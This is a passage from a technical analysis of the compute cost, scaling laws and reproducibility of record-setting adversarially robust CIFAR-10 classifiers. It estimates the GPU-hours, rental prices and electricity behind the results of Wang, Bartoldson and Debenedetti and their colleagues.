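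Wang and colleagues used a batch of 1,024 on eight cards, or 128 images per card, which takes about 31 GB of memory. Each card also holds the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's momentum and the running average, at about 1.1 GB each. The total is around 35 GB of the 40 GB on each card. A batch of 2,048 would have needed sixteen such cards. By the same estimate, WRN-28-10 needs about 29 GB per card for a batch of 2,048 on four cards. Wang and colleagues say they chose their batch sizes to fit the model and the available GPUs, and by these estimates they probably had little room for larger ones.

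The activation function, the simple operation that follows each layer, uses part of this memory. The record recipes use smooth functions such as SiLU or GELU because several groups have found they improve robustness. The older ReLU function can overwrite its input, so it needs two stored arrays per layer, while the smooth functions need three. Debenedetti and colleagues report that GELU takes about 1.5 times as much memory as ReLU.

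Weight averaging adds little memory or computation. The extra copy of the weights takes about 1.1 GB of the 35 GB, so averaging doubles only the memory for the weights, although Debenedetti and colleagues say that it doubles the memory. Updating the copy takes less than a billion operations, compared with about two thousand trillion for the training step before it. Gowal and colleagues found in 2020 that, without extra data, averaging raised robust accuracy about as much as switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES, which added 1.1 points in their tests. The benefit may be smaller with generated images. Across the 320 models that Debenedetti and colleagues trained, averaging and the choice of loss mattered less with synthetic data, and the size of the network mattered more.

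Splitting the work across GPUs is easy. Each card keeps its own copy of the network and attacks its own images, and the cards need to exchange gradients only once per update. For WRN-70-16, that is about 1 GB every 12 seconds, a small load for cards in the same machine. A group with fewer cards can divide each batch into parts and add up the gradients before updating the weights, so a single card with 24 GB could train the network about 80 images at a time. The obstacle is time, since the 2,000 epochs would take 110 days on one A100.

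Even with eight cards, a two-week run is longer than many shared computing clusters allow. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, were limited to 12 hours per job, so Wang and colleagues' largest run would need 28 consecutive jobs there. Each job has to save the weights, the momentum, the running average and the position in the learning-rate schedule for the next one to load. In their scaling-law runs, Bartoldson and colleagues did not save the position in the shuffled pool, so resumed runs sometimes repeated images. Robustness was not notably different in runs that did save it.

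## What does a whole record-setting run cost?

Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network took about 3,100 A100-hours, including image sampling and training. Renting that much A100 time from a mid-priced provider in 2026 costs about $6,000. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 record probably took six or seven times as much computing. In each project, the published experiments together took at least seven times as much computing as the record run.

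### The published runs, added up

Wang and colleagues give the time per epoch and per five million images, which is enough to calculate the total for each of their runs. The last four columns of the table are calculated from those timings and rounded to the nearest five A100-hours. The last row is a rougher estimate for the 2024 record.

| Network | Generated pool | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Sampling, A100-hours (arithmetic) | Training, A100-hours (arithmetic) | Total (arithmetic) | Sampling's share (arithmetic) |
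|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1M, kept from 5M | 400 | 63.35% | 45 | 90 | 135 | 32% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20M | 1,600 | 67.14% | 175 | 370 | 545 | 32% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50M | 1,600 | 67.17% | 435 | 370 | 805 | 54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1M, kept from 5M | 400 | 65.54% | 45 | 530 | 575 | 8% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5M | 800 | 67.92% | 45 | 1,060 | 1,105 | 4% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50M | 2,000 | 70.69% | 435 | 2,650 | 3,085 | 14% |
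| WRN-94-16 | 300M | 10,000 | 73.71% | 2,600 | 18,100 | 20,700 | 13% |

The totals for the shorter WRN-70-16 runs are less certain than the one for 2,000 epochs, because Wang and colleagues timed this network with a batch of 1,024 but used a batch of 512 for the runs of 400 and 800 epochs. The arithmetic per image is the same, but smaller batches usually keep a GPU a little less busy, so the true totals are more likely to be above these estimates than below them. The same applies to the 400-epoch run of WRN-28-10, which used a batch of 512, while that network was timed with a batch of 2,048.

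Training a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs takes nearly the same total computing time as training a WRN-28-10 for 1,600 epochs on 20 million images, but the smaller network's robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher. Enlarging the WRN-28-10's image pool from 20 million to 50 million added 260 A100-hours and raised robust accuracy by 0.03 points.

### Is the cost of generating images negligible?

Debenedetti and colleagues left image generation out of their cost estimates. They call it negligible compared with training and add that many training runs can share one pool of images.

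Their study used one million images that Gowal and colleagues had already released. Generating a million images with EDM, without filtering, takes about 9 A100-hours. That is under 2% of the time needed to train WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs, and about 10% for WRN-28-10. Generating the images takes a larger share of the compute when training runs are shorter. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained networks for 100 epochs with a single attack step. Based on the number of forward passes, such a run on WRN-28-10 needs about 8 A100-hours, no more than generating the images.

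Generating 50 million images takes more computing than training WRN-28-10. A small network trains quickly, but each image takes the same time to generate whichever network is trained on it.

The argument that several networks can share one pool of generated images is stronger. Wang and colleagues' tables include five CIFAR-10 networks trained on 50 million generated images, two of them for a different kind of attack limit. Training all five took about 6,100 A100-hours. If they all used the same pool, sampling was about 7% of the total. Debenedetti and colleagues' own study of 320 models took more than ten thousand GPU-hours, and sampling one pool of a million images would have been under 1% of that. A group that downloads a pool can ignore the sampling column.

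Bartoldson and colleagues matched the 2023 record with 20% fewer training FLOPs by training a smaller network on more images, but sampling the extra images would take more compute than this saved. The only network and dataset in their paper that fit this description are a WRN-58-12, which has 122 million weights, and a set of 175 million images, 150 million of them unique. At the speeds Wang and colleagues achieved, training would take about 2,100 A100-hours, compared with 2,650 for the 2023 run, and sampling would take 1,300, compared with 435. The total is about 3,400 A100-hours, a tenth more than for the 2023 run.

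Another of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, WRN-82-8, beat the 2023 record by almost a point with about the same training FLOPs. It appears to have used 300 million unique images, which would take nearly as long to generate as the network took to train. The team had already generated these images for other experiments, so this run required no extra generation. A group without the images would need more total compute for the "efficient" configurations than for the 2023 one, unless it could get the images from someone else or generate them faster.

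### Estimating the 2024 record

Bartoldson and colleagues do not say which GPUs they used or for how long, but they give enough detail for an estimate. Their best network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million weights and processed 500 million images, which is 10,000 epochs. Their rule for training FLOPs gives

7,822 × 366 million × 500 million ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹,

in line with their statement that the run needed over 10²¹. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 ran at about 22 trillion operations per second on each A100. At that speed the record run takes about 18,100 A100-hours.

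Generating the run's 300 million unique images, 100 million from each of three generators, adds about 2,600 A100-hours at EDM's 20-step sampling speed. This brings the total to about 20,700 A100-hours, 6.7 times the total for the 2023 record.

The estimate assumes that WRN-94-16 runs as fast as WRN-70-16. This is reasonable, since WRN-94-16 has the same width and more layers, but it could be wrong. The smaller WRN-28-10 ran at only 17 trillion operations per second, and at that speed the training would take 23,400 A100-hours. A program better optimised than Wang and colleagues' might run a quarter faster, which would cut the training to about 14,500 A100-hours.

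The second is the time to generate an image. Wang and colleagues' fastest timing would cut sampling to about 900 A100-hours. But the Discriminator Guidance generator runs a second network as it removes the noise, and if that doubled the time per image, sampling would rise to 3,500 A100-hours. Combining the low figures, then the high ones, gives a range of about 15,000 to 27,000 A100-hours.

The third assumption is the hardware. The run would take fewer hours on newer GPUs, so the estimate measures the run's size, not what the laboratory used.

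The elapsed time depends on the number of cards. By the memory estimate for WRN-70-16, a 40 GB A100 could hold 64 images but not 128, so a batch of 2,048 would need 32 cards. Training would then take about 24 days, or 48 consecutive jobs under the laboratory's limit of 12 hours per job.

### In money

Rental prices for the 40 GB A100, the card Wang and colleagues used, differ by a factor of six. Thunder Compute's *nvidia a100 pricing*, a comparison the GPU rental company last reviewed in November 2026, lists hourly prices of $0.59 on the marketplace Vast.ai, $1.99 at Lambda, $2.74 at Amazon, $3.05 at Oracle and $3.67 at Google. The next table multiplies the totals above by the lowest price, Lambda's price and the highest price. It also gives the electricity, which the next part explains. All the figures in the table are calculated.

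| Run | A100-hours | At $0.59 | At $1.99 | At $3.67 | Electricity, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 20M images, 1,600 epochs | 545 | $320 | $1,100 | $2,000 | 340 |
| WRN-70-16, 50M images, 2,000 epochs | 3,085 | $1,800 | $6,100 | $11,300 | 1,950 |
| WRN-94-16, the 2024 record | 20,700 | $12,200 | $41,200 | $76,000 | 13,100 |

With the error range on the hours as well, the 2024 record could have cost anything from $9,000 to $99,000 at these prices.

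The lowest price is hard to get for a run of this kind. It is the median of only two hosts on Vast.ai, which bills network traffic separately. Those hosts would suit sampling, where each card works alone and an interruption loses little. But training WRN-70-16 needs eight cards that exchange gradients for two weeks, preferably inside one machine. Amazon and Oracle rent eight-card machines, and the whole 2023 record run would cost about $8,500 on Amazon's.

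On Runpod's price page, an H100 costs $4.39 an hour and an A100, the previous generation, costs $2.09, so the H100 saves money only if it trains the network more than 2.1 times as fast. Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ FLOPs with 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s, which works out at about 420 trillion operations per second per card, 2.7 times an A100's rated maximum. If the H100 is really that much faster, the 2023 record would cost about a fifth less on H100s, and its training would take five days instead of two weeks. Neither card gets near its rated maximum on these networks, though, so only a short test run would show the actual speedup.

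H100 rental prices also vary. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which averages prices across many providers, was $2.80 an hour in March 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists $5.97 an hour for reserved, prepaid capacity at Amazon.

Prices also change quickly. The same index was at $6.62 in the second half of 2023, so the same number of H100-hours cost more than twice as much then. The fall has not been steady. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of GPU. The broader index hardly changed over those months. A group that needs eight cards for two weeks may therefore be able to afford the listed price but find no cards available.

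### In electricity

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated electricity use by sampling the power each GPU drew during training, then multiplying it by the training time, the number of GPUs, and 1.58, the worldwide average factor for data-centre cooling and other overheads in 2018. They found that electricity use rose almost in proportion to FLOPs (to the power 0.95), so scaling up an estimate from one run to another is reasonable.

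Wang and colleagues did not publish power readings, but the type of A100 they used draws at most 400 watts. At that maximum, the 2023 record run would have used about 1,230 kWh in the GPUs and 1,950 kWh including overheads. At Debenedetti and colleagues' price of $0.12 per kWh, the electricity would have cost about $230, or 4% of the rental price at Lambda. At their US emissions figure of 566 grams of CO₂ per kWh, the run would have emitted 1.1 tonnes. The same method gives about $1,600 and 7.4 tonnes for the 2024 record.

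These figures leave out the processors, memory and fans in each server, which could add a good deal, but the overhead factor is probably too high for a modern data centre. Either way, electricity is a small part of the bill, and most of the price of a GPU-hour covers the card and the provider's other costs.

### Evaluation

The totals also leave out the final AutoAttack test. For a network with 70% robust accuracy, the test requires 13 million gradient steps, each equivalent to about two forward passes, and 35 million queries of one pass each. Those 61 million passes are as many as training uses in 45 epochs, and they take about 60 A100-hours for WRN-70-16 and 10 for WRN-28-10.

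Testing the network adds 2% to the computing for the 2023 record, or about $120 at Lambda's price, and 11% for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. For the shortest runs in Debenedetti and colleagues' study, testing would take about as much computing as training.

Researchers avoid most of this computation by using a weaker attack while they are still choosing between models. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to results from 40-step PGD, which takes about 1/75 as many passes as AutoAttack. The resulting accuracies are about one percentage point too high, but this matters little when comparing models whose accuracies are inflated equally. Debenedetti and colleagues also used 40-step PGD to evaluate models on a subset of the test images during training.

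### Repeated runs

Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different results, so a careful comparison requires repeating each run several times. Wang and colleagues say that doing this for every experiment would have taken too much computation. The one setting they repeated, a WRN-28-10 trained five times for 400 epochs, took about 460 A100-hours. They took its small standard deviation, 0.12 points, as a sign that all their results have low variance.

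Nobody has checked whether that holds for the large network. Training the 2023 record network five times would take about 13,200 A100-hours, or $26,000 at Lambda's price, even if all five runs shared one pool of images.

The missing error bars matter most when a new record is only slightly better than the old one. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a modified architecture raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07% later in 2023. The gain is about three times the standard deviation measured on the small network, so it is probably real. But if the large networks varied twice as much from run to run, it could easily be luck. Five runs of each architecture would show whether the gain is real, but they would take roughly 26,000 A100-hours if both train at the same speed, which is more than the estimated compute for the 2024 record.

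Debenedetti and colleagues report no confidence intervals either, because repeating every run would have cost too much.

### From one run to a whole project

A record-setting run comes after many others. Wang and colleagues' tables list enough of these runs to estimate the whole project's computing time. Their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 runs add up to about 42,000 epochs of WRN-28-10 and 8,000 epochs of WRN-70-16, or about 20,000 A100-hours in total.

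They also generated 16 pools of five million images to find the best number of sampling steps. That took about 790 A100-hours, nearly twice the time needed to generate the 50 million images used for the record. With those pools and the 50-million-image pools for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the total comes to about 22,000 A100-hours, or about $44,000 at Lambda's price, which is seven times the cost of the record run.

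The true total was higher because this count leaves out the experiments on two other datasets, the training of three diffusion models, the test of different shares of real images, and any crashed or abandoned runs, whose number the paper doesn't report.

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the small network to save computing. They tried seven values of the TRADES weight β and five amounts of label smoothing (training the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class), at about 92 A100-hours per trial. They then used the best values for WRN-70-16. Testing the seven values of β directly on WRN-70-16, at 2,000 epochs each, would have taken 18,500 A100-hours. The best settings for the large network may be different, but no one has tested this.

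Bartoldson and colleagues' project was much larger, but the ratio is similar. They report 238 training runs and over 10²² FLOPs, at least seven times the FLOPs of their best run. At the speed assumed above, 10²² FLOPs take about 127,000 A100-hours, or about $250,000 at Lambda's price. Generating all the images for the study would take about 3,100 A100-hours, only 2% of the total.

Most of that computing went into the scaling laws. Bartoldson and colleagues did 232 runs for them, training eight sizes of network on 29 combinations of generator and dataset size. By their FLOPs rule, those runs took about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, five times as many as the record run. The few remaining runs include the record itself. They had first trained a variety of preliminary models to choose the batch size and learning rate. The 238 runs don't seem to include these models, so the computing they took is probably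 additional.

Groups that build on published recipes also have these costs. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their training program from scratch and spent what they call "non-negligible time (and compute resources)" trying to match earlier results.

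## How much robustness does additional computing buy?

At today's record level, ten times as much training computation adds roughly 2.5 points of robust accuracy if it goes into both a larger network and more images. This estimate comes from the scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict accuracy from computation. The same formulas predict smaller gains from each further tenfold increase, with a ceiling near 90%. A flatter curve that Debenedetti and colleagues published the year before gives about 1.4 points for the same increase.

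### 320 networks and one small pool

Debenedetti and colleagues trained every combination of four network sizes (WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16), two loss functions, two activation functions, five numbers of attack steps from 1 to 10, and two schedules (100 epochs, or 400 with weight averaging). They did all of this with and without a million generated images, which makes 320 networks and took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. They then split the range of FLOPs into 19 equal bins, took the most robust network in each, and fitted a curve to those winners:

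accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01.

On this curve, ten times the computing multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, so a network at 60% gains 1.4 points. The published exponent has only two decimal places, and the rounding alone allows anything from 0.7 to 2.1 points. (Anyone using the formula should also know that it doesn't work with FLOPs counted one by one. The largest runs would come out near 80%, and the best network in the study reached 60.14%. Counting in trillions gives about 61%, so that is probably the unit.)

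Electricity use and emissions grow almost in proportion to FLOPs, so the tenfold increase that adds 1.4 points also emits about nine times as much CO₂. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling alone may not solve the problem. They noticed, however, that accuracy rose faster with computing in networks trained on generated images, and recommended more work on extra data.

### A formula for network size, image count and image quality

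Bartoldson and colleagues increased the number of images along with the size of the network. Each of their eight network sizes trained on datasets of 5 million to 100 million images, at several levels of quality. Since a network saw almost every image only once, a longer run always meant more distinct images. They fitted the results with a formula adapted from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models:

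L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A/N^α is the part of the loss that a larger network would remove, and B′/D^β is the part that more images would remove. E′ would remain even with an infinite network and infinitely many images. (The exponent β has nothing to do with the weight β inside TRADES.)

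The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Doubling either the network or the number of images therefore cuts its own term by about 15%. The other two quantities depend on image quality, measured by FID:

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse images raise the floor E′. They also reduce B′, so adding more of them helps less. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs on images from one generator and the two quality exponents to runs on images from three others. The formula then predicted the losses on two sets of images that they had kept out of the fit.

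They converted loss to accuracy with a fitted straight line, accuracy (%) = 125.75 − 74.96 × L, where L is the loss. For their two best-known networks and the 2023 record, at the FID of the best generator, the formula gives 71.2%, 73.7% and 70.8%. The measured accuracies under AutoAttack are 71.59%, 73.71% and 70.69%. The agreement is a little lucky, because the line predicts accuracy under PGD, which runs about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The real networks also trained partly on CIFAR-10 photographs, unlike the runs used to fit the formula, and this probably offsets the gap.

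### Why the 2023 network was too large

Training FLOPs are proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget, doubling the network size halves the number of training images. Since the two exponents are almost equal, the loss is lowest when the network term and the image term are about the same size. If one term is larger, shifting compute to reduce it lowers that term by more than it raises the other.

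For the 2023 record (267 million weights, 100 million images processed), the network term is 0.064 and the image term is 0.109. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too little data. With the constants as printed, the best split of the same computing budget is about 93 million weights and 290 million images.

A test of this used WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights and a nearly even balance, 0.085 against 0.082. With about the same training FLOPs as the 2023 record and less than a third of the weights, it reached 71.59%, 0.9 points higher. The formula accounts for about 0.4 points of that gain. Some of the rest may come from better images, since two of the three generators had a lower FID than the one used in 2023.

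According to the formula, a larger budget should go toward enlarging the network and the dataset by almost the same factor. With ten times the FLOPs, the network should be about three times as large and the dataset should have 3.3 times as many images. But when Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at the best runs at each budget, they found that with the worst generator, most additional computing should go into the network, because that generator's images stopped being useful sooner.

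Three different fits to the data give different ideal network sizes, but all three imply that the 2023 network was too large. One weakness is that the main fit excludes networks under 100 million weights that trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks did worse there than the formula predicted. WRN-82-8 falls in that excluded region, but it did better than predicted, and putting those runs back hardly changed the constants.

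A smaller network also takes less computation to run once trained. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training FLOPs to reach the same loss, but by the same arithmetic it needs about 2.2 times as many images.

### What the next tenfold increase should buy

If computing is always split in the best way, both terms shrink in proportion to FLOPs^−0.117. Ten times the computing therefore removes about 24% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, whatever the starting point. All the percentages in the table are calculated from this relationship and the fitted constants. "Best current images" have the FID of the best generator in the study (1.65), and "perfect images" have an FID of 0, as if the supply of real CIFAR-10 photographs were unlimited.

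| Training FLOPs | Best current images | Perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| 10²¹ | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10²² | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10²³ | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| 10²⁵ | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| 10³⁰ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| No limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The only direct test at the top of the range fits the table well. WRN-94-16, which set the 2024 record of 73.71%, used 6.6 times the training FLOPs of WRN-82-8 and scored 2.1 points higher, or about 2.6 points per tenfold increase in FLOPs.

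By this formula, perfect images at 10²¹ FLOPs would give slightly more robustness than a hundred times the computing with current images. Going from 20 EDM sampling steps to 10 raises the FID from 1.82 to 2.48, which by the same formula lowers robustness by about one point for a network of the 2023 size. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of only half a point, but on a small filtered pool. Recovering one point with more computing would take well over twice the training FLOPs, so the full 20 steps are worth using.

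Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about 700 million times as many as their record run used.

The 90% ceiling is less certain than the rest of the table. The largest networks in the fit reached about 71%, and estimating the ceiling means extending both the loss formula and the straight line nearly twenty points beyond that. One of the alternative fits has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. With the images available now, the main fit gives about 84% and the alternative about 79%, because in the alternative imperfect images limit a network however many of them there are. These estimates apply to wide residual networks trained by this recipe, and a different architecture or training method could have a different ceiling.

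### Do people reach 100%?

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining errors occurred because an attack within the 8/255 limit can sometimes change what the picture shows. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that WRN-94-16 had misclassified. Assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly, the team calculated an average human accuracy of 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

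They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that too few of the test-takers (three people and GPT-4) could recognise the labelled object. Some of these images showed nothing clear. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Removing the invalid images raises the record network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

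The match with the ceiling is suggestive, but the study is too small to confirm it. People classified only about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, and their accuracy on the same photographs before the attack was about 25% higher. Because they also misread a fair number of the originals, part of the 10% human error probably comes from photographs that are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy.

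### Why the two studies read so differently

The largest setting in Debenedetti and colleagues' grid was a WRN-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with a million generated images. Wang and colleagues trained the same network at that setting with better images and reached 65.54% robust accuracy. When they trained it for 2,000 epochs with 50 million images, it reached 70.69%. That is a gain of 5.2 points for five times the training computation, whereas the power law predicts about one point.

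The fixed pool of images explains much of this. Debenedetti and colleagues had a million images, so they could use additional computing for a larger network, more attack steps or up to 400 epochs, but not for new images. The biggest gains since then came from training longer on many more images.

The small image pool doesn't fully explain why Debenedetti and colleagues' curve is so flat, because a larger network helps even with a small pool. In Wang and colleagues' runs with a million images and 400 epochs, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 2.2 points of robust accuracy for 7.4 times the FLOPs, or about 2.5 points per tenfold increase. Another likely cause is that Debenedetti and colleagues' WRN-70-16 scored 3.7 points below the published result for the same setup, since a shortfall in the runs that use the most compute flattens the whole curve.

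Both studies conclude that scaling this recipe will not achieve human-level robustness, and they recommend better data and methods. They aren't fully independent, since they share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the same laboratory project helped fund both.

### What happens if the images have to be paid for

The compute-optimal rule counts only training FLOPs, not those used to sample images. Because it favours smaller networks trained on more images, it shifts computation from training to sampling.

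Bartoldson and colleagues' appendix lists runs on 150, 175, 300, 349 and 500 million images without saying which network each run used. The 2023 training budget is enough to train WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights, on about 338 million images, so its run was probably the one on 349 million. That run drew on a pool of 300 million unique images, the same number RobustBench lists for WRN-82-8. One in eight training images was a real photograph, so the run needed about 305 million generated images, just enough to use the whole pool once.

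At the speeds Wang and colleagues achieved, training WRN-82-8 takes about 2,700 A100-hours and generating its images takes about 2,600. The total of 5,300 is about 70% more than the 3,085 A100-hours for the 2023 record. Narrower networks may run a little slower per operation, which would add to the training time.

We can recompute the optimum to include the compute for generating images. Training the 267-million-weight network takes 26.5 A100-hours per million images, and EDM takes 8.7 to generate them. Generating an image therefore takes as much compute as training a network of about 88 million weights on it. The table gives the formula's predictions if the 2023 budget of 3,085 A100-hours has to cover both generation and training, and every image is new.

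| Weights | Images affordable | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 79 million (WRN-82-8) | 186 million | 70.2% |
| 188 million (the optimum) | 113 million | 70.6% |
| 267 million (WRN-70-16) | 88 million | 70.5% |

When the computing for sampling is included, the best network has more than twice as many weights as WRN-82-8. The 2023 network is still about 40% larger than the best size, but it loses only about 0.1 points as a result. Because the constants are rounded, that difference is too small for the order of the last two rows to mean much. The claim that the 2023 run wasted a lot of computing on too large a network therefore holds only if the images take little or no additional computing, as for a team that already has the pool.

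A faster sampler would shift the balance back towards smaller networks. At Wang and colleagues' fastest timing, generating an image takes as much computing as training a network of only 29 million weights on it.

Reusing images might avoid most of the problem. The scaling laws treat every image as new, so they don't cover the gain from training on the same image again. Wang and colleagues' small network did as well with 20 million images, each used about three times, as with 50 million. If that holds for WRN-82-8, using 100 million images three times each would cut its total to about 3,600 A100-hours. Nobody seems to have published that test for a network of this size.

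### Evidence since 2024

No group appears to have refitted the CIFAR-10 laws with newer generators or architectures. In April 2026 RobustBench still listed WRN-94-16 first at 73.71%, so the table's prediction for 10²² FLOPs remains untested. Newer work on scale has mostly moved to ImageNet, and its implications for these laws are mixed.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a very large vision transformer, a different type of network from the ones here, on the web-scale image dataset DataComp-1B. The model beat the previous ImageNet record for this kind of attack limit by 11.4 points. This gain is far larger than the CIFAR-10 laws would suggest, and it shows that the flat part of the CIFAR-10 curve isn't a general property of adversarial training.

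Generated images have been harder to use at that scale. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, note that earlier attempts on ImageNet brought limited improvements. They found that the loss began to oscillate during training, which led to overfitting. After changing the training strategy to reduce this problem, they reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, which they attribute to both more synthetic data and larger models. ImageNet tests normally limit the attacker to perturbations of 4/255, so this score can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 scores.

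Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times the data lowered the attackers' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. This is only weak evidence against the even split between network and images in adversarial training, because most of these models were trained by ordinary methods and they differed in much more than size. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets beat others trained on far more images, which fits better with the importance of image quality in the CIFAR-10 formula.

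In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues raise a different doubt about the CIFAR-10 gains. They ask whether very large generated pools resemble the benchmark's test images so closely that they inflate the scores. If so, part of the gain from a larger pool would not carry over to new photographs. The scaling laws would also overstate the value of additional images, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted them to losses on those same test images.

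## Can other groups reproduce the published results?

Groups that start from the original team's code and images generally reach the published scores. Debenedetti and colleagues, who wrote their own training program, fell 3.7 points short of DeepMind's figure and never found out why. There is less evidence for the two latest records. Outside teams have run close variants of the 2023 recipe at full length, but the 2024 record seems to be based on a single training run.

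### Four ways to check a score

A group checking a published score can choose how much of the work to repeat. The table lists four options and the computing each would take for Wang and colleagues' 2023 record, based on the earlier estimates.

| What the group does | What it needs from the original team | A100-hours (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluate: run AutoAttack on the released network | The trained weights | 60 |
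| Retrain: run the released program on the released images | Code, images and settings | 2,650 |
| Reimplement: write a new program from the paper | A complete description, and the images | 2,650, plus debugging |
| Repeat everything: generate new images, then train | Code or a complete description, and the diffusion model | 3,085 |

RobustBench's maintainers routinely re-evaluate the models they list. Gowal and colleagues reported 66.10% accuracy for their best network under AutoAttack plus one further attack, and RobustBench lists it at 66.11%, a difference of one test picture in 10,000. Anyone with the weights can also run tests that the original team didn't. For example, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report 89.71% accuracy for the 2023 record network under a much weaker attack limit, 2/255.

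But a re-evaluation tests only one set of weights. If a team trained several networks and published the one that scored best by luck, the re-evaluation would still confirm its score. Only new training runs can show whether the recipe would produce an equally good network.

The sampling step also seems easy to repeat. Bartoldson and colleagues generated their own EDM images instead of using Wang and colleagues' pool. Both teams report an FID of 35.54 with 5 sampling steps, 2.48 with 10 and 1.82 with 20. The samplers add no randomness after the initial noise, so the same starting noise gives the same image. The identical scores suggest that both teams ran the same public program on the same random seeds, or that one team reused the other's figures.

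### A rebuild that came out 3.7 points low

To handle all 320 of their configurations, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a new training program on top of timm, a widely used PyTorch library of image models. They implemented each component from the papers' descriptions and consulted the code released with those papers.

One of the 320 configurations was meant to match a published DeepMind result for a WRN-70-16 with GELU activations, trained for 400 epochs with TRADES, ten attack steps, weight averaging and one million generated images. Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%, but the rebuilt version reached 59.92%, and the best of all 320 networks reached only 60.14%. DeepMind had reached 60.73% with a WRN-28-10, a network about a seventh of the size, though that run lasted 800 epochs according to Wang and colleagues' table.

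Debenedetti and colleagues then checked their code, architectures and settings again, "without any luck". They had also followed advice on handling batch normalisation during the attack from Rahul Rade, who had published a PyTorch version of DeepMind's 2020 recipe. They concluded that the methods may depend on "relatively brittle features" that do not survive small changes in the training setup, and advised researchers to find setups that tolerate such changes before using more computing power. They conceded that an exact reproduction "may not be impossible".

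Neither the training images nor the choice of checkpoint explains why Debenedetti and colleagues scored lower than the published result. They trained on the million images that DeepMind had released, and they chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on a subset of the test images, which should make the score slightly too high, if anything.

### A brittle recipe or a hidden mistake?

If the recipe were brittle, small changes to it should cause large drops in robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues changed one setting at a time on a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. The table shows the resulting changes in robust accuracy, in percentage points, and the last row gives the rebuild's shortfall.

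| Change | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard deviation over five runs) | ±0.12 |
| TRADES weight β of 8 instead of 5 | −0.16 |
| TRADES weight β of 2 instead of 5 | −1.03 |
| No label smoothing | −0.52 |
| CutMix instead of ordinary cropping and flipping | −0.54 |
| Images generated without a specified class | −0.90 |
| Batch of 128 instead of 512, same learning rate | −1.31 |
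| The timm rebuild, compared with DeepMind's WRN-70-16 | −3.66 |

No single change causes a loss close to the size of the shortfall. Someone who set β to 2, dropped label smoothing, used the wrong kind of CutMix and cut the batch to 128 would lose about 3.4 points, assuming the losses add up. These tests used a small network and one program, so a WRN-70-16 might be more sensitive. Still, the results don't seem very sensitive to the ordinary settings.

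Debenedetti and colleagues' own data also suggest that small changes to the recipe do not have erratic effects. They trained a simple statistical model (gradient-boosted decision trees) on 70% of their 320 results, using only six facts about each run: the number of weights, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, whether it used generated images, and whether it used weight averaging. The model predicted the remaining 30% with high accuracy, which would be hard if small changes had erratic effects.

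Another team has also come close to DeepMind's figure. Wang and colleagues' comparison includes a 2022 result by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, who trained a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs with a million generated images and reached 63.74%. That is 0.16 points from DeepMind's figure, which Debenedetti and colleagues missed by 3.66 points. Pang's team used nearly the same setting as DeepMind but was testing its own method, so the result isn't a strict replication.

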